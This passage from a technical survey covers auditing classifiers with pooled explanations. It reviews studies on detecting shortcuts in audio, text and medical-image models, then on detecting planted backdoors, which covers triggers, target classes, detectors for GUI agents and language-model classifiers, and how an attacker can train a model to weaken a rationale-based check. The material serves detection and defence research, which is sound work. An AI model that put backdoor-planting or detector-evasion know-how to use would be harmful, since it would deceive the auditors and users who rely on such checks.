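| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

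The first four classifiers had each learned its shortcut, and the method named the shortcut correctly for three of them. For the other, it gave "continuous sound", a vague description of wind that might still lead an auditor to listen to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

Bolaños and colleagues also trained five classifiers on clips without the extra sounds, and none of those sounds appeared in the results. This evidence is weaker if the explained clips came from the same clean recordings, because they contained no laughter that could appear in an explanation. A harder test would explain the decisions of a classifier trained on clean clips when it is given clips that contain laughter. The dog classifier comes closest to that test, but it is only one case.

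The finding of no false alarms also covers only the five extra sounds. The clean applause classifier's concepts included "beep" and "explosion", and the dog classifier's included "sneezing". According to Bolaños and colleagues, audio models mislabeled applause as "explosion" and a small dog as "sneezing". They suggest that "beep" came from music cut into short pieces, since 15 of the 30 applause clips had tags related to music. An auditor who didn't know which sounds the researchers had arranged would have to investigate these concepts along with "laughter".

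### Testing suspects in text

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) put most of the effort into testing candidate shortcuts. The candidates come from a language model rather than from pooled explanations. The model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a particular word. Each pattern is written as a short piece of code that returns true or false, so it can be used to find every text that contains the pattern.

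Each candidate pattern must pass three tests. It must be associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, after a correction for the number of patterns tested. The classifier must also over-predict that label when the pattern is present but the true label is different. Finally, the classifier's probability for the label must fall when a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning.

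The main experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or neither. The odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that alone doesn't show that any classifier uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten patterns for the language model BERT and six for another, RoBERTa. They recovered two shortcuts known from earlier research, treating negation as a sign of contradiction and treating shared words as a sign of implication. RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction patterns that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data.

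Two further results support these tests. Retraining with groups balanced on the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that the shared-words shortcut fails. For classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the procedure confirmed no patterns, and retraining on the rejected patterns did not help.

The rewriting test is weaker when a text contains several suspect patterns, because by default the language model tries to remove them all at once, and every pattern that disappears can get credit for the change in the classifier's output. If "never" usually occurs alongside another negation, the test could confirm both when the classifier uses only one. For a dataset of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and keeps the others. An auditor would need this version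 before concluding that the classifier relies on a particular word.

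## What does the evidence from medical imaging show?

Most evidence on pooled explanations of medical images comes from heatmaps and other heuristics. These have no formal guarantee, so the evidence applies to formal methods only by analogy. Some of the difficulties, such as lining up the X-rays of different patients, would also affect sufficient reasons. Heatmaps can also highlight pixels that the model ignores, but sufficient reasons would avoid this if they were minimal and held over the full feature space.

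### Shortcuts in clinical models

The metal token in the pneumonia X-rays is one of many shortcuts found in clinical models. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) list several more in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays used text markers, such as the letters that label the patient's left and right sides. Other models used chest drains or the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, also lists rulers and the origin of pathology slides.

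Many of these marks carry information because a clinician has already examined the patient. A doctor is more likely to mark or measure a mole that looks suspicious, so a model that detects the ink is partly relying on the doctor's opinion. It could then fail on moles that no doctor has looked at, where a hospital would most want its help.

Measuring model performance also helped reveal these shortcuts. The pneumonia study compared a model's performance at different hospitals, and the skin-marking study examined how ink affected a melanoma classifier's performance. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) count the COVID-19 study among the successes of explanations, but point out that explanations have often succeeded when researchers already knew or suspected what the shortcut was. An auditor who receives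 a new model may have no such suspicion.

### Signals planted in X-rays

To test explanations without that advantage, Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on data with planted shortcuts. The classifiers estimated the age category of a hand from an X-ray, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified the breed of a dog. The researchers planted each shortcut by adding a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag "MGH", the initials of a hospital.

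They then added the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, they called the model spurious. If fewer than 10% switched, whatever the signal or class, they called it normal.

Three measures compare the heatmaps of these models, using an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones:

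- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's heatmaps, for images with the signal, with a map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look as if it used the signal too.

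The table gives results for two of the four types of heatmap. A gradient map colours each pixel according to how much changing it slightly would affect the model's score. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative influences as it works backward through the network.

| Task and signal | Heatmap | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, tag | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
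| Bone age, tag | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Bone age, blur | Gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bone age, blur | Guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Knee, tag | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Knee, tag | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Knee, blur | Gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Knee, blur | Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The heatmaps highlighted the visible tag in tagged images, but they were much worse at showing that a model relied on blur.

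The false alarms are more worrying for pooling heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal models' heatmaps with the map that highlights only the tag. For bone age, the normal models' gradient maps scored 0.56, not far below the spurious models' 0.65. For dogs, the normal models scored 0.76 and the spurious models 0.71, so the models that ignored the tag seemed to rely on it slightly more. Averaging thousands of such maps would reduce the noise but would not remove the false alarms.

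Some of these alarms may be logically correct. A normal model can still switch its answer on almost 10% of images when the tag appears, so it does depend on the tag, though rarely.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the two models' maps did look different. That difference doesn't help an auditor much, because two normal models trained from different starting values might differ just as much, and the comparison doesn't show which model is faulty.

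Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept defined by example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the radius, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ detectably. Concept-based reasons have the same weakness, since a tag that is missing from the vocabulary can't appear in the histogram. Automatic segmentation only partly solves this problem, since it isolated the tag in 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

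### What people did with the explanations

In a separate experiment, 200 people judged whether to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings of the spurious models:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
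| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious models. Among people without a warning, explanations lowered the ratings of these models from 4 to 3, but part of that drop may reflect general caution. People who saw influential training images without a warning also gave normal models a 3, while those who saw no explanation gave them a 4.

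The one success came from a score for a whole class, which is a kind of pooling, and someone had to name the concept first. The experiment is weaker evidence about clinicians, because a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and a radiologist looking at an X-ray might notice things that the participants missed in pictures of dogs.

### Information that people cannot see

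A heatmap might contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to recognise. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a model was spurious, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy in this test is the explainer divergence score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

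They also criticise the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simulation, they compared perfect heatmaps with pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was nearly the same for both, at 0.991 for the perfect heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, even though the detector's accuracy was 82% with the perfect heatmaps and 51% with the noise.

The main experiments used pictures of simple shapes with a small square, a stripe or noise as the planted signal. Some of the detector's accuracies were:

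| Pictures and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The detector often succeeded even on pictures that had no signal and came from classes that never appeared with the signal. For the 3D shapes, its accuracy on heatmaps of these pictures was at least 98%, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps that would alert a person.

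Pooling could make weak evidence of this kind much stronger. For the flat shapes with a planted square, the detector judged 59% of the unaffected pictures correctly. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 pictures would be right about 97% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller, because heatmaps from one model tend to share peculiarities.

However, the detector does not solve the auditor's problem, because Cardozo and colleagues trained it on models with the same planted signal it later had to detect. An auditor who could produce those models would already know the shortcut. The detector may also be responding to a side effect of training on altered images rather than to the model's reliance on the signal. Training it on squares and testing it on stripes would be closer to the real task, as would using X-rays, which vary far more than drawings of shapes.

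### Comparing rankings of image regions

Achara and colleagues replace the trained detector with a direct comparison between models. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a model uses cues related to a recorded attribute such as the patient's sex. People generally can't see these cues in an X-ray, so looking at heatmaps one by one would not help much. OSCAR works as follows:

1. Take the model under test and train two others. One performs the same task but learns from data in which the attribute is balanced across diagnoses. The other predicts the attribute itself.
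2. Compute a heatmap for each test image with each model.
3. Divide the images into regions, average the heatmap within each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images. This gives one ranking profile per model.
5. Measure how far the profile of the model under test resembles that of the attribute model, after removing what the balanced model's profile can explain.

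The balanced model plays the role of a reference model, as in the statistical comparisons described earlier. Suppose the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and an X-ray has only four regions:

| Region | Balanced model | Model under test | Sex classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of the lung | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Middle of the lung | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Breast shadow | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoulder | 4 | 4 | 2 |

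The correlation between the last two columns is only 0.2, because the base of the lung matters to the diagnosis and not to the patient's sex. The balanced model's column has a correlation of 0.4 with the model under test and −0.8 with the sex classifier. Writing T for the model under test, S for the sex classifier and B for the balanced model, the partial correlation is

$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}} = \frac{0.2 + 0.32}{\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.36}} \approx 0.95$$

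The two models deviate from the balanced ranking in nearly the same way. The partial correlation is also a sum of contributions from each region, so OSCAR can map them. Here the breast shadow contributes 72% of the total. Four regions are far too few for a real test, but the calculation is the same with hundreds.

Achara and colleagues tried the method on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The X-ray model learned from 10,000 images in which every patient with fluid around the lungs was a woman and every patient without it was a man, except for 25 men with fluid and 25 women without. The face model had to recognise blond hair in data where nearly all the blond people were women. In the brain scans, nearly all the patients with Alzheimer's disease were men.

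| Images | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet50 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Faces | InceptionV3 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Brain scans | 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. The ordinary correlation hardly changed for X-rays, so the comparison with the balanced model was essential.

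Achara and colleagues also used the maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions inside the network, which should help if a map has located the shortcut. For the ResNet50 face model, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while moving the map's values to the wrong places left it at 21% on average. For the X-ray models, accuracy on the worst-served group changed little, from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3. The signs of sex may be spread across the whole X-ray, and the fluid has no fixed position, so there may be no small set of regions to suppress. OSCAR's correlation flagged both kinds of shortcut, but there is much less evidence that its map located the shortcut in the X-rays.

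The method's p-values look too small. They come from shuffling the regions, which assumes that neighbouring regions are unrelated. ResNet50's final convolutional layer divides an image of this size into only 49 cells, and the software stretches the heatmap over as many as 784 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar ranks in every model, and shuffling destroys that similarity. Achara and colleagues also resample the images to get confidence intervals, which avoids this problem but measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

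Because OSCAR uses medians, it can miss shortcuts that affect only a small share of images. If a model relies on a metal token in 10% of the X-rays, the median rank of the token's region may barely change. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut could be confined to a subset of the data and suggest combining OSCAR with methods that search for such subsets. The images must also be aligned so that each region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. Someone also has to choose the attribute in advance, so OSCAR can test a suspicion about sex or age but can't search for shortcuts in general.

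### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis groups similar heatmaps and doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested how well it recovers shortcuts they already knew about. They used small datasets with few examples that broke the shortcut, and a hospital might have to work with similar data.

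One task was to recognise breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In one version of the data, 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy images came from the other. The model was 99% accurate on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% accurate on a balanced test set. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis was 9.2%.

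Grouping the heatmaps worked fairly well for the cancer images. The method assigned 11 of the 500 to the rarer hospital, and eight of those assignments were right. Delzer and Bender could not find usable groups for the healthy images. A few of those slides had a black bar across part of the picture, and the method grouped the images by the bar instead of by colour.

The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it might have been another shortcut, though Delzer and Bender did not test whether the model used it. An auditor with no prior suspicion who found the bar could easily have stopped there and missed the much more common difference in colour.

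In another version, the healthy images came equally from the two hospitals. The method then produced groups for them, but only 65% to 71% of the assignments were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a third dataset, the task was to tell immature ovarian follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but the model could use the follicle's size instead. Growing follicles are rarely small, and when the method labelled one as small, the label was correct 63% of the time.

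Delzer and Bender got even these results only by trying many settings and then drawing group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could get the same results. Consistent patterns within a group seemed to matter more than clear heatmaps, which did not necessarily produce better groups. Eight or ten unusual images may be too few to form a group.

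Sorting images into the wrong groups can also cause a correction method to lower a model's accuracy. One such method requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut. It raised average accuracy across the four groups of follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% when given the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when given labels from the heatmaps.

Sufficient reasons could be just as hard to group. A colour difference covers the whole slide, so the sufficient reasons for two images could consist of entirely different pixels even though the model uses the same colour in both.

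### Tests that need no explanation

The balanced test set exposed the breast cancer model's weakness without any heatmaps. The same was true of the ResNet50 X-ray model that Achara and colleagues tested, which was right for only about 26% of patients in its worst group. If a dataset records the hospital or the patient's sex, comparing accuracy across groups is a natural first step. However, a gap in accuracy may have a cause other than a shortcut. For example, a disease may look different in older patients, or the training data may include too few of them.

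*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these cases by defining a shortcut through age as an effect of age that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition is narrower than reliance on age, which may be medically justified because many diseases become more common with age.

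To measure how much information about age a chest X-ray model contains, researchers froze the part of the network that extracts features and trained a new output to predict age from them. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs, the predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age. The model therefore contained some information about age, and its error rates varied with age, but neither fact shows that it used age to make the diagnosis.

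Brown and colleagues varied how much information about age the model learned. They trained the network to predict age and the disease together, and adjusted how strongly the age task influenced the shared features. A positive setting encourages the network to represent age, and a negative one discourages it. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings, and checked whether the models that represented age more strongly were also less fair.

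In the following table, a positive correlation means that models with more information about the attribute were less fair.

| Task and data | Attribute | Correlation | p-value | Evidence of a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, larger age gap | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 | No |
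| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 | No |

The test responded as it should when the researchers altered the data. Increasing the age difference between patients with and without fluid from about three years to 11.2 made the correlation much stronger. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer significant.

The experiment also shows that the amount of information a model encodes is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Brown and colleagues compared models that could predict age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life for the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on the data with the larger age gap. Achara and colleagues found much the same for sex. A simple classifier could predict sex from the features of their ResNet50 X-ray models about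 as well when the training data was balanced as when it was extremely skewed.

When detecting an enlarged heart, some of the models with less information about race were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut could be reduced without losing accuracy. In the data with the larger age gap, models with less information about age were about twice as fair but slightly less accurate.

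The acne result is the most interesting and the least certain. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model contained a lot of information about age, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade. An auditor who saw signs of age in a heatmap or a sufficient reason might well have blamed a shortcut. Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness has some other cause, because it did not change systematically with the amount of information about age. But the correlation between the two was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut for the original X-rays. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold, which is weak evidence that they differ in kind.

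Training 125 models takes a lot of computation and requires the original data. It also tests a training method rather than the particular network that a hospital has bought. Achara and colleagues tried a variation that needs much less computation, in which they removed from a trained network's features the direction that best predicts the attribute. This had a negligible effect on the predictions, even for models trained on extremely skewed data. They suggest that information about sex is spread over many directions, so removing one is not enough. A negative result from this test therefore does not rule out a shortcut.

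*ShortKit-ML* combines several of these approaches, including tests of what a model's features contain, comparisons between groups of patients and searches for subsets with unusual errors. But most comparisons between groups need a recorded attribute. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show the metal token, an auditor can't compare them with the rest. Explanations can help here even if they are often wrong, because they can suggest a feature to label and test.

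## Can pooled reasons reveal a backdoor?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually by altering some of its training data. The model works normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it outputs a class the attacker chose, called the target class. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. An auditor usually has only ordinary photographs, and the classifier's accuracy on those doesn't reveal the backdoor. The trigger may not appear in any of the auditor's data, unlike the pneumonia model's metal token, which appeared in the hospital's X-rays.

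### What clean inputs still show

Sufficient reasons can help because they also cover feature values that the auditor has never seen. Suppose a backdoor gives the target class on any input whose trigger features are set to the attacker's values. For any clean input outside the target class, changing only the trigger features can then change the decision, so the decision would count as biased if those features were protected. Darwiche and Hirth do not discuss backdoors, but their theorem on biased decisions implies that every sufficient reason for such a decision contains a trigger feature.

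For example, suppose a clean model outputs 1 when a ∧ b holds, and the attacker's model computes (a ∧ b) ∨ t. The trigger is t = 1, and t is 0 in all clean data.

| a, b, t | Decision of both models | Reasons in the clean model | Reasons in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | {a}, {b} | {a, t}, {b, t} |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | {b} | {b, t} |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | {a} | {a, t} |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | {a, b} | {a, b} |

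The models agree on all four inputs, so no accuracy test on clean data can distinguish them. But every reason for class 0 contains t in the backdoored model, and none does in the clean one. The reason for class 1 is the same in both. An auditor who doesn't know the target class would therefore, for each class, pool the reasons for all decisions for any other class.

One reason per input is enough for this test. If the backdoor works on only 90% of the inputs outside the target class, the result still holds for that 90%.

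Most triggers have more than one feature. Suppose the trigger is a square of nine pixels that must all be white, and these pixels are black in clean images. Keeping any one of them black blocks the trigger, so each reason might contain only one of the nine, and each pixel's formal feature attribution could be as low as 1/9.

Contrastive explanations keep the trigger's features together. In the small example, {t} is a contrastive explanation for all three inputs in class 0, while {a}, {b} and {a, b} each apply to one. With the square, the same nine pixels could be a contrastive explanation for every image outside the target class. The sign of a backdoor is one small set of features that moves all these images into the same class when set to the same values each time.

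### Triggers that nobody planted

A clean model can show the same sign. In the clean model above, setting a and b to 1 turns every 0 into a 1, just as setting t to 1 does in the backdoored model. Setting the features in any global explanation of a class forces the model to predict that class. In Darwiche's digit network, for example, whitening three particular pixels turns any 1 into a 0.

Single images are even easier to attack, since changing a few pixels often changes a network's answer. An auditor therefore needs to find one change that works on many images. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) describes a program that draws a few clean images at random and tries to prove that no patch of a given size, placed at the same position in each image, would move them all into the target class. A trigger that works on 90% of images would work on all five images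 in a random sample 59% of the time, so repeated proofs that no such patch exists are evidence against a backdoor.

For one small digit network and target class 0, 95 rounds of five images were enough to accept that no trigger of the given size works 90% of the time, with the test's error rates set at 1%. The number of images per round is a compromise, because the program would nearly always find a successful patch with one image and would probably run out of time with 10,000. Pham and Sun also found patches with a fairly high success rate in some networks supposed to be free of backdoors.

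Long reasons cause another kind of false alarm. In De Palma and colleagues' tests, the standard procedure produced reasons that averaged 452 of 784 pixels. If 1,000 reasons each contained 452 random pixels, a random set of nine pixels would have about a two-thirds chance of including at least one pixel from every one of the reasons. Finding a small set that does so is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The auditor would still have to find values for those pixels that force the model to predict one class, then paste them into new images and run the model.

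### Triggers that the reasons miss

The derivation requires reasons that hold over the full feature space. Distance-restricted reasons can therefore omit a trigger such as a white square on a dark background, and so can sample-based reasons. In the clean data above, every input with b = 0 is in class 0, so {b} is a sample-based reason and t never appears.

A trigger that works anywhere in the image is also hard to recognise, because it makes the reasons longer without making any region stand out. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 676 possible positions in a 28-by-28 image, and each reason has to block all of them. This takes at least 81 pixels, because 81 such patches fit side by side without overlapping.

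If the attacker computes a different change for each image, there may be no fixed set of features and values to find. A faint pattern blended into the whole image has fixed features but no single location. *IDEA* (2026) tests a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces. The detector examines the screen regions that an attribution method ranks highest. When it examined only the top region, it detected all the patch and pop-up triggers, compared with 82.7% of the blended ones. Examining four regions raised detection of blended triggers to 89.8%.

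### Heatmaps that stay the same

The detectors that researchers have tested use heatmaps and other heuristic explanations instead of exact reasons. An early one, *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), needs only clean images. For each of several images, it computes a heatmap for every class, showing what would raise that class's score. Huang and colleagues expect the heatmaps for an ordinary class to vary with the image, but those for the backdoor's target class to keep highlighting the trigger's location, even though the trigger is absent.

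Their program measures how much each class's heatmaps vary between images, how much of the image they highlight and how smooth they are. It combines the three measures and flags any class whose result is unusually low. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, it flagged only the target class in all 20 set-ups, which varied the trigger's pattern, position and size. An earlier detector, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict each class, much as the contrastive argument suggests. It flagged the target in 13 of the 20 set-ups, sometimes along with a wrong class.

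Pooling the heatmaps across images was not enough by itself to identify the backdoor's target class. When the measures were tested separately, persistence across images flagged the target and two classes that were not targets, and the other two measures flagged nothing. Huang and colleagues also weighted the measures differently for digits and traffic signs. An auditor with a new dataset would have to choose weights without a known backdoor to check them against.

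The false-alarm rate is largely unknown, because the experiments included only one clean model per dataset. Neither was flagged, but a detector that flags half of all clean models would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and report no false-alarm rate.

A detector's measured false-alarm rate may not hold for clean models from a different training process. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in a model's weights instead of its explanations. The first version of its detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

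### Detectors that need the trigger in the data

Other methods look for triggered examples in a dataset that already contains them. An auditor could use these methods to check suspect training data, but not to check a downloaded model when only clean inputs are available.

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, study networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, where the trigger is a small group of connected nodes. They first checked whether an explanation would display the trigger. In one example the explanation kept all six of the trigger's edges, and in another it lost most of them. They therefore compute seven measures, most of them from the explanation process, such as the network's confidence when it is given only the explanation. A graph counts as suspicious on a measure if it falls beyond the 25th or 75th percentile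 of clean graphs.

When Downer and colleagues required at least two suspicious measures, average accuracy ranged from 57% to 80% across six kinds of attack. It was lowest for clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to graphs that already belong to the target class. They prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged graphs that are backdoored with the share of backdoored graphs that the method flags. For clean-label attacks, the best setting had an average F1 of 0.83 out of 1.

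That score is less impressive than it looks. When the method required all seven measures, it flagged almost nothing and was 13% accurate on clean-label attacks, which suggests that about 87% of the graphs in those tests were backdoored. If so, flagging every graph would score about 0.93. The results for random triggers are more convincing, because the method scored 0.81 and flagging every graph would score about 0.65 by the same calculation.

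In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) pool explanations more directly. Their network classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. They planted a backdoor in 1% of the data by setting a packet's maximum time-to-live, a limit on how far it can travel, to 66 instead of the usual 62 to 64. They then computed how much each feature contributed to each benign verdict and clustered the results.

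| Trigger | Triggered records in the small cluster | Triggered records in the large cluster | Clean records in the small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 3,233 | 3 | 0 |
| Two features | 3,143 | 430 | 0 |

In both experiments, the trigger features differed most between the clusters, so an analyst would know which features to inspect. The separation was worse for the two-feature trigger, with 12% of triggered records in the wrong cluster. Høyheim and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or correlated features. They planted both backdoors themselves and did not test a clean network, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

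This network would be good for testing exact reasons because it is small and each reason would take only 121 solver queries. Adding the one-feature trigger to malicious traffic cut the network's accuracy on that traffic from 91.3% to 5.2%. For at least 94% of the malicious records that the network had classified correctly, every exact reason must therefore contain the maximum time-to-live, even if the auditor's data never contains the trigger value of 66. A network without the backdoor may use that feature too, so the auditor would need a reference model to judge whether that share is unusual.

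Pooling also helped in the image tests in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which scores each defence by how much it reduces the attack's success and how much it reduces accuracy. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, judging inputs one at a time scored 0.63 on average, and clustering them scored 0.70. At a poisoning rate of 5%, clustering scored 0.97.

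Language models can explain their own decisions, but these explanations are generated text and guarantee nothing. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a classifier for a label and a short rationale, then measure how many of the rationale's words come from the input. They set the alarm threshold on 256 clean examples, aiming to flag 5% of clean inputs. Across two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack, the method outperformed every detector they compared it with. An attacker who knows about the check can weaken it by training the model to use words from the input in its rationales. A second check, which tests whether the quoted evidence supports the label, recovered only part of the lost detection performance.

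### A backdoor or a feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures as cats when they added a hat. Every altered training image was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, so a detector would have no obvious basis for flagging it.

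Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". The formula (a ∧ b) ∨ t has the same reasons whether t stands for a sticker, a hat or a tennis ball.

Pichler and colleagues prove a related statistical limit on detectors that use a trained model and some clean data to decide whether an attacker poisoned the training set. If inputs can take infinitely many values, every detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack, and more clean data doesn't help. For 28-by-28 images with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images is finite, but a low error rate would still require a training set of more than 10⁹⁰⁰ images. The result doesn't apply if poisoned examples could never occur in clean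 data, and it doesn't rule out detectors that work against particular kinds of attack.

These arguments concern where a behaviour came from, while exact reasons describe the behaviour itself. If a small patch moves every photograph into one class, an auditor can prove it and anyone can exploit it, whether or not someone planted that behaviour, but the auditor can't infer from the proof that there was an attacker.

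Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector must rely on an assumption, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, since any stronger feature would make a better trigger. A feature's strength is how much the model's output changes when one more training example contains it. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate how training examples affect one another, then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforce each other. Across eight attacks, their method ranked a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one 74% to 96% of the time.

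In one of the eight, the assumption failed at first. The trigger was in 5% of the training images, so half of the data already contained enough examples for the model to learn it, and adding one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the failure by measuring the strength of a trigger they had planted, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger could not do.

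## What can pooled reasons add to a fairness audit?

Fairness auditors usually know which features to suspect, because a law or policy names them. If they have the model, they can test directly whether it depends on those features and use pooled reasons to see which people this affects. Neither step alone shows whether groups get equal results, which many fairness audits measure.

### Dependence and disparity

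*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides the statistical criteria for fairness between groups into three families:

- Independence: each group gets favourable decisions equally often.
- Separation: among people with the same actual outcome, each group gets favourable decisions equally often, so error rates match.
- Sufficiency: among people who get the same decision, each group has the same actual outcomes equally often.

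A classifier can fail the independence criterion without using the protected feature, and pass it while using the feature. Suppose 100 people from rich hometowns and 100 from modest ones apply to the college:

| Hometown | Good grades, passed exam | Good grades, failed exam | Bad grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Modest | 30 | 20 | 50 |

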